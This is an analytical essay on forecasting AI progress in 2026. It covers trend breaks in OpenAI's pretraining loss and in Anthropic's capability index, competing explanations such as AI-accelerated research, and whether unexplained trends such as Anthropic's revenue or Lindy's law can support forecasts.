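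Later models did not show the slowdown that the fitted curve implied. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the ECI in November 2026. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe this score as above the earlier trend for reasoning models. A line that started at o1-mini's score of 137 and rose by 14 points a year would have reached about 167. Since a steady rise in the ECI goes with exponential growth in the time horizon, horizons should by now be gaining more hours each month than they did in mid-2025. This evidence is indirect, but it is hard to reconcile with an inflection in June 2025.

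The two-part model was still a sensible way to think about progress up to then. Mowshowitz concludes from OpenAI's loss data that, apart from the unusually large GPT-4.5, the company's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from reasoning and other training after the base model. The base part had been nearly flat, but it began to improve again at about the time the paper came out, which nobody could have predicted by fitting a curve to the earlier time horizons. Ge and colleagues offered their curve to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, not as a rigorous forecast. It fitted the data just as well as the exponentials and then failed, which makes it a fair illustration of the general problem.

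### OpenAI's pretraining loss in 2026

The third break is in pretraining loss. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the log-perplexity of OpenAI's base models, with a break in February 2026. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. This means that the geometric average of the probabilities the models gave to the correct tokens grew by about 2% a year before the break and about 17% a year afterwards. At these rates, the loss fell further in the nine months after the break than in the three years before it.

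The factor of seven is uncertain. METR later gave a range of four to ten, depending on how one fits the lines, according to Techkoll's Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). OpenAI admits that its sample of held-out code is small, and Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement.

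One possible artefact comes from how the models divide up text. If a model's losses on a 100-token passage add up to 60, its average loss is 0.60. A model with longer tokens might divide the same passage into only 90, and its average loss would then be 0.67 even if it predicted the passage equally well. OpenAI switched to a new set of tokens with GPT-4o. If its plot doesn't correct for this, the plot may hide some of the progress made after GPT-4 and make the earlier line too flat, which would exaggerate the break. But this wouldn't explain why the loss fell so quickly in 2026 unless OpenAI changed its tokens again.

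If the break is real, AI may have caused it by speeding up research. Much of the work of improving pretraining is trying different data mixtures and measuring the results, which AI agents can do. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, cite this suggestion from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt. In their own small-scale experiments, better data had saved more computing since 2019 than better model designs had. AI could therefore plausibly have helped, but this doesn't explain why the break came in February.

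Another explanation is that OpenAI had put off improving its pretraining and then made two years of improvements at once. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, calls this the null hypothesis that other explanations have to beat, and thinks METR should have included it. gw draws on a remark by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together. According to gw, it was already widely known that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining in those two years. Raschka recalls that pretraining kept improving but was boring, and that most attention had gone to reinforcement learning.

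GPT-4.5 supports this explanation. OpenAI released it in February 2025, and its loss was similar to that of GPT-5.5, a model from after the break. OpenAI could therefore already reach a lower loss if it was willing to train a larger model. The next models had higher losses again, and GPT-5.2's loss was still close to that of GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. A flat line like this reflects the company's choices about what to build as well as its technical ability.

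More computing power is a third possible cause, but the total supply of chips doesn't seem to have changed pace at the right time. Bogaart and colleagues report that the computing capacity the industry adds each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Steady growth like this wouldn't bend the line by itself, but it could if a company kept its pretraining runs the same size for two years while its stock of chips grew. If the stock grew 2.5-fold each year, the company could then make its next large run about six times as big in one step. This is what gw calls a compute overhang, and it works together with the delay.

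Other measures also favour the delay explanation. According to Techkoll, METR found no break in early 2026 in either the ECI or its own equivalent, the METR Capability Index. If AI were speeding up all of OpenAI's research, these measures should have risen faster as the loss improved. If OpenAI had instead moved effort from reinforcement learning back to pretraining, the loss could improve sharply while overall capability stayed on its previous trend. METR's researchers offer a similar possible explanation in a research note of 5 December. They suggest that models differ in how well they use a long answer to work through a problem, and that OpenAI's models have relied on this skill and on base-model quality in different proportions at different times.

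METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though the break from its earlier trend is less obvious than OpenAI's. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was relatively flat, so Anthropic may have had less to catch up on. But if both companies' losses did start falling faster, a delay at OpenAI can't fully explain the change. Help from AI is one of the things that could have affected both companies.

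The explanations fit the same data points but lead to different forecasts. METR's two rates imply that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.18 between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and November 2026, or 0.05 a year on average. If OpenAI was only catching up, that average is a rough guide to the rate that might follow once it has caught up. If AI is speeding up the research instead, the recent rate could continue or increase.

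| After November 2026 | Fall in log-perplexity over the next year |
|---|---|
| The catch-up ends and the loss returns to its average rate since GPT-4 | 0.05 |
| The rate since February 2026 continues | 0.16 |
| AI speeds up research enough to double that rate during the year | 0.23 |

These figures are only illustrations. The loss has a floor, because no model can predict every word a person will write, and nobody knows how close the best models are to that floor.

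*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes how a similar catch-up could follow a deliberate limit. Pachocki had proposed that companies agree not to train models below a certain loss until they can monitor them better. While the limit was in force, companies would keep discovering better methods that they couldn't use. If a company later broke the limit, it could apply all these methods at once and return to something near the old trend. Anyone who looked only at the loss after the limit ended would see very fast progress and might mistake it for a lasting acceleration.

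### Anthropic's later break

Anthropic's models also had a trend break in late 2025. Anthropic calculates its own version of the ECI, called AECI, from public and internal tests. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports METR's estimate that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR had no decisive evidence that AI caused much of this acceleration.

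The size of the break depends heavily on where one puts it. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives Anthropic's estimates from around the release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. If the break comes at Claude Opus 4.5, the slope rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.9. If it comes one model later, at Opus 4.6, the slope rises from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.3. The second estimate depends mainly on Mythos Preview, which scored about 8 points more than a model released two months earlier, a gain that had previously taken about six months.

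In May, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it was too early to say. Mythos was a single data point, and Anthropic might have used an unusually large amount of compute to train it that it couldn't keep increasing. AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but Todd thought the gain was probably too small to cause a large acceleration.

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, quotes METR as confident in its November report that a faster increase in training compute did not cause the change in trend, and says METR also rejected the idea that there was only a single jump. dprkay redrew the trend lines with both a jump at Mythos and a change of slope. With these lines, scores rose 1.63 times as fast after the jump as before, instead of 1.9 times. The difference matters for forecasts because a company can't count on another jump next year. dprkay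 adds that the margins of error are wide enough for the whole pattern to be noise.

People also disagree about why the slope changed. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of comments on the forum LessWrong, nostalgebraist points out that the 2024 break was specific to OpenAI. Its models began to improve about twice as fast, overtook the rest and so set the pace for the whole industry. Anthropic's models sped up about a year later, also by a factor of about two, and have since taken the lead. Each company therefore seems to have sped up once. If AI had instead doubled the speed of an industry that had already doubled its speed once, the leading models would now be improving at four times the original rate.

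Nostalgebraist argues that the simplest explanation for the second break is that Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later than OpenAI. Nobody credited AI agents with the 2024 break, because agents then weren't good enough to help much. The second break looks just like the first, so it would be odd if it needed a new cause.

The ECI partly supports this argument. Four times the old rate of 6 points a year would be 24, whereas the scores from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5.2 imply an average of about 17. But this average covers more than two years and could hide a recent acceleration. Two breaks of the same size can also have different causes, and METR had access to evidence that nostalgebraist didn't. However, METR says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. dprkay notes that one of the Anthropic researchers quoted in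 the report preferred an explanation that didn't involve AI, and that the company blacked out this explanation. Two of the eleven researchers quoted mentioned hiring, and one of them thought it was the biggest factor.

Most of the public evidence is therefore compatible with nostalgebraist's explanation, though METR's judgement that AI was the main cause deserves some weight because of its access.

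### Evidence that could separate the explanations

Raschka asked for a plot of loss against training compute, which would be a good start. If the new OpenAI models lie on the same curve as the old ones, larger training runs are enough to explain the break, but if they lie below it, OpenAI must have found better methods or data.

Patel and Han show how to separate the gains from better training text and better recipes for building models. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe and a published collection of training text. They trained small models on combinations from different years, such as an old recipe with new text, and compared their scores on ten fairly easy tests. Better text improved scores as much as using 12 times the compute, and better recipes as much as using 3.7 times the compute. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they were equivalent to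 using about 44 times the compute.

The experiment varies the training recipe and the data separately. An ordinary release history can't provide this comparison, because each new model comes with both a new recipe and new data. The results may not hold for the largest models. Patel and Han point out that small models benefit more from carefully chosen text, while many recipe improvements matter mainly because they make very large training runs possible. OpenAI could repeat the experiment at a larger scale, using its own methods from before and after February 2026.

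Such an experiment would show which improvements mattered, but not whether people or AI had found them. To show that, OpenAI would have to publish when its researchers discovered each one and how much they had relied on AI. If most of the ideas dated from 2024 and early 2025, when agents were much weaker, the delay would be the better explanation. If agents had found most of them in the months before the break, the case for feedback would be much stronger. At Anthropic, it would help to know when large-scale reinforcement learning began and how fast the research staff grew.

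The next few models will provide evidence even if no one publishes more. If OpenAI was catching up, its loss should soon fall more slowly. If nostalgebraist's explanation is right, Anthropic's scores should stay on a straight line with the new slope. If AI is speeding up research and each better model adds to the effect, the lines should keep getting steeper. A single new model wouldn't be enough to decide between these explanations, since including Mythos alone more than doubled the estimated change in slope.

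Observers also need to watch more than one measure. Kaplan says loss helps predict how strong a model will be after pretraining, but reinforcement learning has produced large gains in capability with almost no change in loss. If OpenAI's loss levels off next year while its ECI score keeps rising, the company may have moved its effort back to reinforcement learning.

### Forecasts with an explicit mechanism

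Some forecasters modeled the causes of AI progress instead of only extending a trend line. The best documented case is the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. Its model includes a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, and the dates it predicts depend heavily on how strong that loop is before AI can do the research alone. In December 2025 the group published a new version that put the full automation of coding about three years later than its previous model had, mainly because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before that point.

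In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues changed direction. They now think AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow its development. Before this update, even the author who expected it soonest gave it only an even chance of arriving before 2029. The main new evidence was METR's estimate that research at Anthropic was already moving about twice as fast.

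The longer forecast of December 2025 therefore lasted less than a year. The group had identified a cause that may well be important, but had probably underestimated its strength. Because the model's mechanism was explicit, the group could use METR's estimate to identify which number to change, but the revised forecast depends just as heavily on the new number. METR's estimate is uncertain, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that it compares recent progress with a period that ended in October 2025. If nostalgebraist is right that Anthropic was adopting reinforcement learning on a large scale at that point, much of the difference between the two periods has nothing to do with the feedback loop.

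Other forecasters expected a slowdown because, once reinforcement learning used about as much compute as pretraining, companies could no longer expand it quickly by taking chips from other uses. On this account, the acceleration in time horizons would bring future progress forward by less than a year, and then growth would return to roughly the old pace.

Claude Fable 5.2's score in November shows no sign of the slowdown, although the reasoning about chips was sound and dprkay thinks reinforcement learning may already take too large a share of training compute to double again. By then OpenAI's pretraining was improving quickly again and AI may have been helping with the research, so other causes could have taken over as the first one weakened. Someone who predicts a slowdown from a single limit has to know that nothing else will make up for it.

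Pachocki now expects that new training methods, found with AI's help, could bring a burst of progress as early as 2027. This forecast also has an explicit mechanism, and OpenAI's next loss measurements will be an early test of it.

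## Whether a trend with no known cause can support a forecast

Pachocki gave a reason for expecting faster progress in 2027, but many AI forecasts only extend a line. Some critics think such forecasts are worthless. The physicist David Deutsch made the general case in a 2009 TED talk, arguing that a good explanation is hard to vary, meaning that its details can't be changed without spoiling it. The ancient Greeks explained winter by the grief of the goddess Demeter, whose daughter had to spend part of each year in the underworld, but a different god with a different grievance would have explained it equally well. The tilt of the Earth's axis also explains winter, but it implies that Australia has summer at the same time, so the explanation would fail if Australia didn't. Deutsch warned that when people hear that a trend will continue, without a "hard-to-vary account of what causes that trend",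 they are being told that "a wizard did it".

In May 2026, critics of AI forecasting applied this to the revenue of AI companies. One of them called extrapolation without a causal explanation mysticism. Their argument comes to this:

1. A trend continues only if its causes persist.
2. Someone who doesn't know the causes has no evidence that they will persist.
3. Therefore the trend gives that person no evidence about the future.

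This is a narrower complaint than Hume's, because the critics are happy to rely on past experience once they know the cause.

### Anthropic's revenue

Revenue appeals to forecasters because it requires few assumptions. Customers decide what AI is worth to them, whereas METR has to choose which tasks to test. Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown 300-fold, from about $100 million in 2023 to $30 billion in the spring of 2026, or by a factor of 6.7 a year. The critics extended this trend and got $9 trillion in 2029 and $2.7 quadrillion in 2032. The 2032 figure is 24 times the world's current annual output. To match it by then, the world economy would have to grow by 70% a year, and it normally grows by 3% or 4%.

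They also pointed to the sandwich chain Jersey Mike's, whose sales grew from $2.68 billion in 2022 to $4.2 billion in 2025. At that rate, its sales would exceed the present size of the American economy in about sixty years. We don't expect this to happen because we know roughly why people buy sandwiches.

Later figures allow a check on the revenue line over a shorter period. They are run rates, the yearly revenue implied by the latest month. According to *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run* (Ehsan, 2026), Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of usage charges by 13 and adds twelve times its monthly subscriptions. The company cautions that the result is neither standard accounting revenue nor a forecast (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026).

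Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* puts Anthropic's revenue run rate at $30 billion in April. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's Revenue Run Rate Tops $65 Billion Ahead Of Expected IPO* puts it at about $9 billion at the end of 2025. A forecaster in April could have extended either the three-year trend, in which revenue grew 6.7-fold a year, or the trend of the latest quarter, in which it roughly tripled. The table extends both from $30 billion at the start of April. The July figure comes from Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026), and the other two reported figures come from Ehsan.

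| 2026 | Reported run rate | Growing 6.7-fold a year | Tripling every quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of July | $65 billion | $57 billion | $130 billion |
| End of September | $71 billion | $78 billion | $270 billion |
| End of October | $81 billion | $91 billion | $389 billion |

The three-year line did well. After seven months it was 12% too high, or slightly too low if the $30 billion figure is from the end of April, in which case the line gives $78 billion for October. The line through the latest quarter was too high by a factor of almost five. Both lines used correct figures from the same company, so a forecaster needed a reason to prefer one period to the other. In May, even people who thought the revenue growth was important said it would be foolish to project the tripling for the rest of the year.

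Growth has slowed since then. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that quarterly revenue rose by about 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third. Staying on the three-year line requires 61% every quarter. One critic had offered to bet that the run rate would be below $125 billion at the end of 2026 and below $200 billion on 1 June 2027. The first bet looks safe, because monthly growth would have to rise from October's 14% to about 24% for the run rate to reach $125 billion in time. The second is much closer, because another seven months at October's pace would bring the run rate to about $200 billion, though the average pace since July would bring it to only about $135 billion.

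The revenue line was therefore a useful guide for half a year, even to someone who knew nothing about Anthropic's customers. This counts against the claim that an unexplained trend is no evidence at all. The critics' doubts are far more reasonable over the much longer period covered by their figures for 2029 and 2032.

### Evidence from a trend's survival

People can have some evidence that causes will persist without knowing what the causes are. Suppose that half of all trends are robust, with a 5% chance of breaking in any year, and half are fragile, with a 40% chance. A forecaster picks one at random and can't tell which kind it is. After five years, 77 of every 100 robust trends are still going, but only 8 of every 100 fragile ones. If the forecaster's trend is one of them, the odds are about ten to one that it is robust. Its chance of lasting another year is then 92%, up from 78% at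 the start.

But forecasters seldom pick trends at random. They look through many measurements and publish the ones that make a good line. Suppose they began with 100 robust trends and 2,000 fragile ones. After five years, 77 robust trends and about 156 fragile ones would be left, so two thirds of the survivors would be fragile. A survivor would have a 72% chance of lasting another year. That is better than the 62% for the original collection, but not very reassuring.

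Data collected after a trend is published are a better test of it than the data it was fitted to, because nobody could have chosen the trend to match them. METR published its trend line in March 2025. AI agents' time horizons have kept growing exponentially since then, but faster than the original seven-month doubling time implied. The later data therefore support the trend's exponential shape but count against its slope.

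To support a forecast, a trend must also have survived changes that could have broken it. Swedish drivers kept left for two centuries, but nothing tested the habit in that time. The trend in time horizons has survived several such changes, including new chips, much larger models and a new training method. It hasn't yet gone through a long fall in investment, so its survival is weak evidence of what would happen in one.

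A trend can also persist while its causes change. Scott Alexander (2026), in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, gives the example of the airspeed record, which rose through several generations of engine. Each type improved until it approached its limits, and then a better type took over. A forecaster who understood propellers but did not know about jets would have predicted the end of the trend decades too early. The record eventually stopped rising at about 3,500 kilometres an hour, because no country had enough reason to pay for the next type of engine. The trend had depended throughout on people's willingness to pay for faster aircraft, a cause that an engineer might have overlooked.

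The first premise therefore holds only if "causes" includes whatever keeps producing new causes. The second premise is false, but a weaker version is true. Someone who doesn't know the causes can't tell which changes would break the trend, and so gets no warning when one is coming.

### Lindy's law

Alexander agrees with the critics that the best way to predict how long a trend will last is to understand the process behind it. For example, people can forecast an epidemic if they know how fast the disease spreads, how often patients recover and how many people can still catch it. He thinks AI forecasters understand some of the process behind AI trends, such as how much data centres cost, but not why scaling laws work or how long researchers will keep finding new sources of training data. For someone who doesn't understand the process at all, he recommends Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that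 a process will last about as long again as it has already lasted. By this rule, a show that has run for two weeks will run for about two more.

The rule follows from assuming that we are looking at the trend at a random moment in its life. Say that it has lasted T years so far and will last L years in total. Without further knowledge, the fraction of its life that has passed, T/L, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The trend ends within the next t years if L is less than T + t, which means that T/L is greater than T/(T + t). The chance of that is

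1 − T / (T + t) = t / (T + t)

Alexander counts seven years of rapid AI progress, starting in 2019. The formula then gives a 2/(7 + 2), or 22%, chance that the trend ends within two more years. The chance that it ends within seven more years is 50%, so the median is seven more years. Alexander also calls this the average, but the average under this formula is infinite because a few trends last extremely long.

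He illustrates the formula with two geysers. It gives an 86% chance of an eruption within the next hour for one that last erupted ten minutes ago, and about one in 900 million for one that last erupted 100,000 years ago. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott reasoned the same way when he visited the Berlin Wall in 1969. The Wall was eight years old, so he gave it an even chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It fell 20 years later.

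Critics object that the rule depends on when one happens to look, and on the last day of every show's run it does predict that the show is only halfway through. Over a whole run, though, it is right half the time, as a median prediction should be. If a show runs for 100 nights, the prediction that it will run for at least as long again is right on the first 50 nights and wrong on the rest. The serious weakness is that all the mistakes come in the second half of the run. The rule predicts the longest remaining run just before the end, so it can't warn anyone that the end is near. When the airspeed record stopped rising in 1976, people had been flying aeroplanes for 73 years, and the formula gave the trend less than a 3% chance of ending within two years.

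Another objection is that ordinary life is full of counterexamples. A driver who has gone 100 metres towards a wall and has 10 metres left shouldn't expect to go another 100. But this driver can see the wall, and Alexander recommends the rule only to people who know nothing relevant. It is hard to find anyone in that position. Even the choice of T needs some knowledge of the subject, as becomes clear from counting the years of AI progress in different ways:

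| Start of the trend | Years so far (T) | Chance that it ends within two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2012, when neural networks began to win image-recognition contests | 14 | 13% |
| 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2 | 7 | 22% |
| 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared | 2 | 50% |
| February 2026, when OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall faster | 0.8 | 71% |

There is a case for both 2019 and 2024. To choose between them, a forecaster has to make a causal judgement about whether reasoning models continued the process that was already producing progress, which favours 2019, or replaced it with another, which favours 2024. Strevens argued that people can talk about a mechanism without understanding it, but forecasters can't count how many years a mechanism has operated unless they can recognise it. The choice of metric also matters, because a change that breaks the trend in pretraining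 loss may leave the trend in time horizons intact.

Lindy's law also doesn't predict whether a trend will speed up or slow down when it breaks. The 2024 break was an acceleration. If half of all breaks in AI trends were accelerations, a 50% chance of a break within two years would mean only a 25% chance of a slowdown. People who use the law to argue about dangerous levels of capability need the probability of a slowdown, which the formula doesn't provide.

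Alexander concludes that anyone who claims AI will never reach some worrying level has the burden of proof, and should either present a model of AI progress or explain why they don't start from Lindy's law. This is fair to someone who says "never", because that is a confident forecast, but less fair to someone who only says that nobody knows. Someone who argues that a trend is no evidence should be uncertain, because that argument gives them no more reason to expect a slowdown than to expect the trend to continue.

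Few sceptics of a trend line simply remain uncertain. *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, objects that METR's line had few points and that nobody understood deep learning well enough to justify extending it. The post relies instead on two other patterns that people extrapolate. One is interest rates, which economists would expect to rise if investors thought AI was about to transform the economy, and the other is the many failed predictions of human-level AI since the 1960s. Readers replied that interest rates depend on many other things. A note added to the post in 2026 says, "It looks like I was wrong!"

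### A straight line against a wrong model

Knowing something about the causes can make a forecast worse. Alexander collects cases in which experts expected a trend to level off but it continued. United Nations demographers have repeatedly predicted that the fall in birth rates would soon slow, but in the countries he discusses it continued at the same pace. The International Energy Agency kept expecting new solar installations to level off, but they kept growing. If installations grow by 30% a year and a forecaster assumes they will stay flat, the forecast is too low by a factor of 3.7 after five years. His example from AI is the S-curve that Ge and colleagues fitted to METR's time horizons.

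These forecasters were right that the trends had to end at some point, but wrong about when. Alexander chose the cases because the forecasts failed, so we can't use them to estimate how often a straight line beats a forecast of levelling off. His essay also mentions epidemics and the airspeed record, which did level off. Still, the failed forecasts show that knowing a limit exists is of little use to a forecaster who doesn't know how far away it is.

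In the chip industry, simply assuming that the number of transistors on a chip would keep doubling every two years or so would have worked better for a long time than forecasting from known physical limits. Chipmakers use light to print circuits, and the wavelength of the light restricts how fine the circuits can be. An engineer in 1990 could have worked out roughly where the methods of the time would run into trouble. Chipmakers got past this limit with extreme ultraviolet light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Researchers had demonstrated the basic optics by 1986, but it took about three decades to get them working in factories, and few people in 1990 would have included them in a forecast.

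By one rough comparison, time predicted the number of transistors slightly better than the industry's total investment did until about 2010. One possible reason is that opposing causes roughly cancelled out. Each improvement was harder than the last, but better chips helped engineers design the next generation. A model that included only some of these causes could easily do worse than one that included none. After about 2010, investment would probably have been the better predictor, because it slowed along with the trend.

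A model can also fail because it needs more numbers than a straight line does. Suppose a forecaster predicts Anthropic's revenue by multiplying estimates of the number of customers, the usage per customer and the price. If all three estimates are 30% too high, the forecast is more than twice what it should be, even though the mechanism is correct.

People who knew far more than that about Anthropic's revenue seem to have underestimated it. The critics cited a leaked internal projection of $150 billion for 2029 as evidence that the company itself expected much slower growth. By October 2026 the run rate was more than half that amount, and if it only doubled over the next year, it would pass $150 billion in the autumn of 2027.

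Experience with other, much smaller companies was no better a guide. Figures from ICONIQ, an investor in software firms, suggest that each time a fast-growing company's revenue doubles, its growth rate drops by a third to a half. Late in 2025, an analyst projecting OpenAI's revenue assumed a similar slowdown. Anthropic's annual revenue run rate grew by about 800% in 2025, to $9 billion. Had the pattern held, its growth would have slowed to between 100% and 240% a year after three more doublings, at $72 billion. Instead it grew by 800% in the first ten months of 2026.

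The best defence of causal models is that even an incomplete one helps a forecaster decide what to watch. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue between the second and third quarters. Without them, revenue would have grown by about 52% instead of 47%. Lower prices therefore explain little of the slowdown from 144%, and a forecaster should examine other possible causes, such as customers using less or the company running short of computing power. Anthropic has been buying some capacity under short-term contracts that cost significantly more than its long-term ones. According to EconoTimes, it has committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with about half falling before the end of 2030. Outsiders can track whether the data centres involved open on time.

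Someone who only extrapolated the trend line would have noticed the slowdown a quarter late and not known where to look for the reason. Still, none of this information by itself gives a better forecast of next year's revenue. Ehsan reports that Anthropic warns in its filing that growth in the run rate will slow, possibly sharply, but gives no forecast. A forecaster can reasonably take the number from the trend line and use what is known about the causes to decide when to stop trusting it.

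### How the need for causes grows with distance

Suppose that the conditions behind a trend have a 20% chance of changing in any year. The chance that they last for n years is

0.8ⁿ

This is 80% for one year and 33% for five. The rate of 20% is only an assumption, and Lindy's law gives different answers:

| Years ahead | 20% risk every year | Lindy's law, counting from 2019 | Lindy's law, counting from 2024 |
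|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 88% | 67% |
| 2 | 64% | 78% | 50% |
| 5 | 33% | 58% | 29% |
| 10 | 11% | 41% | 17% |

Under Lindy's law, the trend's chance of continuing falls more slowly in later years, because a trend that has lasted longer is more likely to be robust. In the other calculation, the risk of the trend ending is the same every year. The forecaster who counts from 2019 gives the trend a better than even chance of lasting five more years, while the chance is about a third in the other two columns. In all three cases, a forecast for next year can rely heavily on the trend line.

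The error from missing a change in trend also grows the further ahead a forecast reaches. If a time horizon that has been doubling every four months goes back to doubling every seven, a forecast that still assumes four months will be too high by a factor of 1.6 after six months and by a factor of 86 after five years.

Knowing the causes of a trend can lower the estimated risk that it will break, but only for as far ahead as those causes can be seen. Suppose half of the 20% yearly risk comes from a possible shortage of computing power, and the data centres already under construction rule out a shortage for two years. The yearly risk is then 10% for those two years, and the chance that the trend lasts through both rises from 64% to 81%. The chance that it lasts five years rises only from 33% to 41%, because the yearly risk returns to 20% for the last three years, for which nobody has yet started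 building data centres. Forecasting five years ahead requires some idea of what will make companies want to build them.

Limits that hardly matter at first can also become decisive in longer forecasts. If Anthropic's run rate kept growing 6.7-fold a year from $81 billion, it would pass the present output of the world economy in about three years and ten months. Someone forecasting the next quarter can ignore this limit, but someone forecasting 2030 has to explain either what slows the company down or what makes the world economy grow so fast.
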